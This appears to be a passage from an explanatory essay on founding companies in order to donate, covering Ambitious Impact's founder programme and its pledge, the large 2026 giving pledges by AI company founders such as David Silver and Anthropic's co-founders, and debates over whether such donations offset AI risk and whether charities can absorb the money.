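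AIM forecast that each founder would donate an average of $1 million a year, measured as gifts to charities about as effective as those GiveWell recommends. The median was $130,000 and the 95th percentile was $3.7 million. The median is hard to reconcile with Hall and Woodward's records unless it covers only founders who reach an exit. In those records, founders' equity paid nothing in almost three-quarters of outcomes. Commenters doubted AIM's assumption that 40 per cent of its companies would get into Y Combinator, about 20 times the usual rate. AIM replied that finding a good co-founder is one of the hardest parts of starting a company, and that most accelerators expect applicants to have one already.

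The programme lasted three months, and applicants did not need a team or an idea. Participants spent the first month together, testing ideas and possible partners, while AIM paid for their travel, housing and living costs. They then worked remotely on a stipend and prepared to apply to accelerators or raise money.

AIM took no shares in the companies. It had considered taking shares or making the companies donate, but thought investors would dislike it, talented founders would resent losing control, and managing the shares would be a burden for a charity. Instead, participants promised to donate at least 50 per cent of their personal exit earnings above $1 million. By 2025 AIM had added 5 per cent of the first $1 million to the pledge, according to the call for applicants, *Founding to Give program*.

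Baas and T.K. (2026) wrote in *AIM's Founding to Give Program* that all the founders had pledged "50% of their exit money". They didn't mention the threshold, but it still applied to the second cohort, which began in January 2026. *Founding To Give*, the recruiting page of AIM's partner, the School for Moral Ambition, gives the same terms as the 2025 call, although its FAQ puts the threshold at $900,000.

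Over two cohorts, AIM received more than 3,000 applications, chose 38 founders and launched 24 startups. It accepted about one applicant in 80, a smaller share than Y Combinator does. Several founders went on to well-known accelerators, including Y Combinator, but Baas and T.K. did not say how many, so the 40 per cent forecast has not been publicly tested.

### What the pledge added

A reader asked why anyone who wasn't already generous would join an accelerator that asked for half their fortune. Jacintha Baas, who worked on the programme, cited its surveys in reply. Before the programme, the median founder put their chance of starting a company within three years without it at 65 to 75 per cent. But founders said they would have given away only about 10 per cent of the proceeds of an exit without the programme.

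A founder who personally makes $10 million at an exit owes half of the $9 million above the threshold, or $4.5 million ($4.55 million under the later terms). The founder would otherwise have given about $1 million, so if they would have started the company anyway, the pledge adds $3.5 million. If there was a 70 per cent chance that they would have started it without the programme, the expected gift without the programme falls to $700,000 and the gain rises to $3.8 million, less whatever the founder would have donated from a salary.

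On a small exit of $1 million, however, the later pledge requires $50,000, half of what the founders said they would have given anyway. It requires more than 10 per cent only on exits above about $1.1 million, a threshold most founding teams in Shulman's table did not reach.

These are founders' guesses about what they would otherwise have done, and people who have just promised half may underrate how generous they were before. Still, their explanations are plausible. Many said that nobody had asked them before, or that they were not starting a company for the money anyway. Founders in the second cohort overwhelmingly called the pledge a reason to join, because it would attract people who shared their values. Baas recalled only one who counted it slightly against the programme. Founders who hated the idea presumably never applied, so the survey cannot show how much talent the pledge drove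 away.

Each cohort cost AIM about £260,000 directly, mostly for staff and stipends, or about £14,000 per founder over the two cohorts. An independent organisation would pay more, since AIM already had offices and systems. Baas thought one successful company would cover the cost, which the figures support. The two cohorts together cost roughly $700,000 (at about $1.35 to the pound), and a founder who personally made $2.9 million would owe about $700,000 more than the 10 per cent they would have given anyway. This calculation leaves out what the 38 founders could have donated from salaries in the meantime.

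### Why AIM stopped

In June 2026 AIM announced that it would not run a third cohort. It stopped because it wanted to concentrate on nonprofits, its speciality, and because the best versions of the programme would need different staff, founders and contacts. AIM could not yet judge the donations. The first cohort had started in January 2025, and the median company in Hall and Woodward's early data took about four years from funding to exit, so even an ordinary success might not pay out until 2029 or later.

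By then AIM had become more interested in companies that do good through what they sell. It thought these companies were concentrated in a few fields, such as health and biotechnology, where customers or insurers will pay for something useful. In a country with widespread health insurance, for example, a company can profit by keeping patients out of hospital. AIM thought an incubator focused on one such field would find better co-founders, customers and investors than its own broad programme had.

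AIM still considered founding to give promising, but only for well-suited founders working at the frontier of AI, the field whose company founders made very large pledges in 2026. AI had changed how people build and value software, which made startup results even more uneven and harder to predict. AIM therefore thought a programme devoted to donations should be based in a place like San Francisco, aim for the largest exits and support hundreds of companies a year.

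A larger programme has a much better chance of producing a very large success. In Shulman's table, about 2 per cent of venture-backed teams made over $100 million. If all 24 of AIM's startups raised venture capital and did as well as those teams, the chance of at least one passing that mark would be 37 per cent. With 200 companies, it would be 98 per cent. AIM also warned that the people best suited to such a programme often have valuable alternatives, and a larger programme would take more of them away from other work.

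## Founders of AI companies as donors, 2021 to 2026

Ambitious Impact now thinks founders at the frontier of AI are best suited to founding to give, and these founders have pledged very large sums. But few of them say they started a company in order to donate, so their pledges, like most of those made through Founders Pledge, are weak evidence about whether an altruist should start a company.

### Why they founded the companies

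Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Its stated mission is to help the world make a safe transition to very powerful AI, not to donate its profits. But KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that years before, as doctoral students, two of the founders spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. They were Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive.

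Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. She told WIRED in 2025 that she did not identify with the movement's label. These ties make it more likely that the founders' promises are sincere, but they don't show that the founders started Anthropic to earn money to donate.

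David Silver gave a scientific reason for founding Ineffable Intelligence. He had led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In a statement quoted in Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026), he argued that the world needed a place to pursue this approach with full ambition, and that he had the record and the team to build it.

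### Silver's pledge

Silver has promised to donate, through Founders Pledge, everything he makes from his Ineffable shares. Tech.eu called it the largest pledge in the charity's history and expected it to reach several billion dollars. The final amount depends on how much the company grows and how much of it Silver owns. In April 2026, investors put $1.1 billion into Ineffable at a valuation of $5.1 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the existing shares, including Silver's, were worth about $4 billion in total, so his pledge was worth less than that.

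A $2 billion pledge from one AI founder would exceed the $1.5 billion that all members of Founders Pledge promised in 2025, so it could account for most of a year's growth in pledges. It would equal about 15 per cent of the $13.6 billion the charity reports for its whole history.

Silver's terms are much stricter than Shulman's suggestion of donating half of any proceeds above $10 million. Apart from a salary, Silver will be no richer if Ineffable sells for $50 billion than if it fails. Sequoia, Lightspeed and others backed Silver even though these terms remove a founder's usual financial incentive. Most founders couldn't count on investors to accept them. Fortune (2026) found from British company records that Ineffable dated only from November 2025, so it raised the largest seed round in European history within about five months. Tomasik's calculator allowed five years for a founder to raise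 any venture money.

### The Anthropic co-founders' pledge

Dario Amodei announced in a January 2026 essay that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders would give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that Amodei feared AI would concentrate wealth enough to "break society" and thought the rich had an obligation to help prevent it. Amodei also regretted that many wealthy people in technology had come to regard philanthropy as useless or fraudulent.

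Anthropic repeated the promise in the filing for its stock-market listing, but narrowed it to the founders' personal equity in Anthropic. According to *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026), the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have no legal force, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

The founders also agreed to a lockup, which bars insiders from selling their shares after a listing, for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026. It could end earlier, after Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and some shares could become available for sale after about 180 days.

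Until then the value of the pledge moves with the share price. The seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. At the offer price of $83, the calculation is:

1.69 billion shares × 80% × $83 ≈ $112 billion

| Share price | When | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| About $59 | Last private funding round | $79 billion |
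| $83 | Offer price, 18 November | $112 billion |
| $97.17 | Close on 19 November | $131 billion |
| $87.64 | Close on 23 November | $118 billion |
| About $120 | 4 December | $163 billion |

The last price comes from Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), which put the shares about 45 per cent above the offer price. The value of the pledge rose by about $44 billion between 23 November and 4 December, over three times as much as all members of Founders Pledge have ever promised. In January, when Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at $3.7 billion, 80 per cent of their combined fortunes came to only about $21 billion.

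The founders could keep the promise without giving up much comfort or control. At the offer price, each founder's remaining 20 per cent would be worth about $4 billion. Under the governance plan Sataua describes, a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder who keeps just 2 per cent of their original shares can still help decide how to cast those votes. However, a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

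Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The company adds one or three shares for each share an employee pledges, depending on how long the employee has worked there.

### Can donations make up for harm?

Critics think building advanced AI is one of the harmful jobs that 80,000 Hours tells donors to avoid. Many effective altruists believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. If a company makes such a catastrophe more likely, its founders' donations may be far too small to make up for the added risk.

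GiveWell's best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, $112 billion would save about 22 million lives, or 0.27 per cent of the people now alive. By this rough calculation, an increase of 0.27 percentage points in the risk of extinction would offset the donations. The real threshold would be lower, because the charities would meet diminishing returns long before they had spent $112 billion. Counting the loss of future generations would lower it further.

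Anthropic's main reply is that it reduces the risk. It has argued since its early years that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, and that developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. If so, the company does good even without the donations. Critics answer that another strong competitor makes everyone move faster. A fairly small change in the risk, in either direction, would outweigh the donations, so counting them doesn't settle the disagreement.

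One can also defend the pledge separately from the company. If the founders would have built Anthropic anyway, the harm happens whether or not they donate, and the pledge can only help. An altruist who starts an AI company to give cannot use this defence, because the company would not exist without the plan to donate, and so any harm it does counts against that plan.

Even for the existing founders, the defence assumes that a pledge doesn't benefit the company. The philosopher Alice Crary would probably disagree. In *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering* (2026), she compared AI companies that promise to safeguard humanity with oil companies that advertise their work for polar bears. A generous pledge might help an AI company win regulators' trust or recruit staff, much as Ambitious Impact's pledge attracted founders. Nobody knows how large this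 effect is at Anthropic, whose staff have many other reasons to work there, including very high pay. Even if a pledge does benefit the company, the money helps its recipients just as much.

### Safety donors who own AI shares

Anthropic's early investors included three prominent donors to effective altruist causes: Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's company FTX paid about $500 million for a stake that amounted to about 8 per cent of Anthropic by early 2024. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake that year for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

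The stake would have been worth far more when Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion. Even if new share issues had diluted it to 2 per cent, it would have been worth $30 billion, nearly three times what FTX's customers, investors and lenders lost. The estate could hardly have waited to sell, because it owed people money. Bankman-Fried had picked a very good investment, but because of his fraud, neither he nor the causes he supported got anything from it.

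Moskovitz and Tallinn have both funded AI safety research while owning shares in AI companies. In the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an investor who is evidently Tallinn defended a policy of roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". The investor argued that refusing to invest would barely slow down well-known AI founders, because they can easily raise money elsewhere. Larger profits also mean larger donations, and the shares should do best if AI advances quickly, which is when the donations matter most.

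This last argument is the reverse of Christiano's worry about donors who are rich when charities least need them. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and AI shares will be worth $3 million in the first case and $1 million in the second. Suppose also that a dollar for AI safety does twice as much good if progress is fast. The good done, measured in dollars spent under slow progress, is then:

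AI shares: ½ × $3 million × 2 + ½ × $1 million × 1 = $3.5 million

A sure $2 million: ½ × $2 million × 2 + ½ × $2 million × 1 = $3 million

The shares do 17 per cent more good than the cash, although both are worth $2 million on average. The advantage disappears if the money arrives too late to spend usefully, or if the investment speeds up AI enough.

Tallinn's first argument is weaker than it looks. One investor who declines makes little difference, but if all safety-minded investors declined, the company might find money harder to raise or have to accept different backers. The writer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn's post refers to functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Tallinn acknowledged that the criticism was fair from that point of view, but still thought venture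 capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start in most cases where safety-minded investors all declined.

The argument that someone else would take their place applies even less to founders than to investors. Investors' money is largely interchangeable, but few people can lead a frontier AI company, so a founder who stays out probably changes more than an investor who does.

Donors with AI shares also have a conflict of interest. A safety organisation might want a law that slows AI development, but that law could cost the organisation's main donor billions of dollars. Donors can reduce the conflict by selling shares or by letting others make grant decisions, though selling gives up the hedge. The founders' pledges would leave effective altruism heavily exposed to one company's share price, the kind of risk Trammell warned about after FTX failed.

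### Can charities use the money?

Olson (2026) predicts in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so the Anthropic founders' $112 billion would equal about 18 per cent of a year's giving. Charities as a whole could use that money over a decade, but this would be harder for the small set of causes that effective altruists favour.

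Yagudin estimated that effective altruism had about $20 billion available in late 2022. Adding $112 billion would multiply that by 6.6. If good rises with the logarithm of funding, the last dollar of the gift would do 15 per cent as much good as the first, and the whole gift would do as much good as $38 billion would if every dollar did as much good as the first. With Open Philanthropy's γ of 0.38, the last dollar would do about half as much good as the first, and the gift would be equivalent to $72 billion. Diminishing returns are therefore serious at this size, but mostly because the earlier dollars would already have done an enormous amount of good. The founders also have not promised to support effective altruist causes, and Amodei's essay stressed inequality.

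Some kinds of giving can absorb almost any amount. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, and at $1,000 each, $112 billion would reach 112 million of them, before costs. Smaller fields can also take in money quickly. Fore (2026) reported in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* that a popular technology podcast led to $40 million in donations for farmed animals, though this is less than a two-thousandth of the founders' pledge.

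Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, warn that many AI donors will put shares into donor-advised funds, take the tax deduction and postpone deciding where to give. American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and have no legal duty to pay any of it out, whereas private foundations must distribute at least 5 per cent of their assets a year. Both writers have an interest in faster giving, since Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly and David Goldberg runs Founders Pledge. Their own figures are less alarming than their warning. Donor-advised funds pay out about a quarter of their assets each year, and although a substantial part goes to other such funds, the average payout without those transfers could still be well above 5 per cent. The stronger complaint is about accounts that have been dormant for years, which the average does not reveal.

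Donors who spend quickly will acquire a lot of influence. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money* introduces a July 2026 discussion of what these fortunes mean for democracy. The speakers were Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and the political theorist Rob Reich. Reich's book *Just Giving* treats large-scale philanthropy as a form of power that is unaccountable to voters and subsidised by tax breaks. Public money would be more accountable, but governments may neglect people abroad, animals and future generations, who have no vote.

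### Do billionaires keep their pledges?

The best-known precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. Over 250 people have signed, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman.

Many signers of the Giving Pledge have not followed through, according to *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026), and French Gates herself thinks that signers have not given enough. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research group that campaigns against concentrated wealth, found in 2025 that 32 of the 57 original American signers were still billionaires, and that their combined wealth had risen by 166 per cent after inflation. It also found that only eight of the 22 American signers who had died had given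 away half of their fortunes.

The living signers can still keep their promise in their wills, and a fortune can grow even while its owner gives generously. Angelo (2026) reported that Buffett has donated over $60 billion and that MacKenzie Scott gave $7.2 billion in 2025 alone, but Buffett admitted that some of his early plans for giving had proved unworkable. The signers who have died are better evidence because they had no more time to keep the promise, but there were only 22 of them, and they were older and more varied than the founders of one AI company.

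If Anthropic's founders kept their promise at the same rate, eight in 22, the expected donation at the offer price would be about $41 billion, over 20 times what members of Founders Pledge have donated so far. The founders' long interest in charity is a reason to expect a higher rate. But they have set no deadline, while signers of the Giving Pledge have to decide by the time they write a will.
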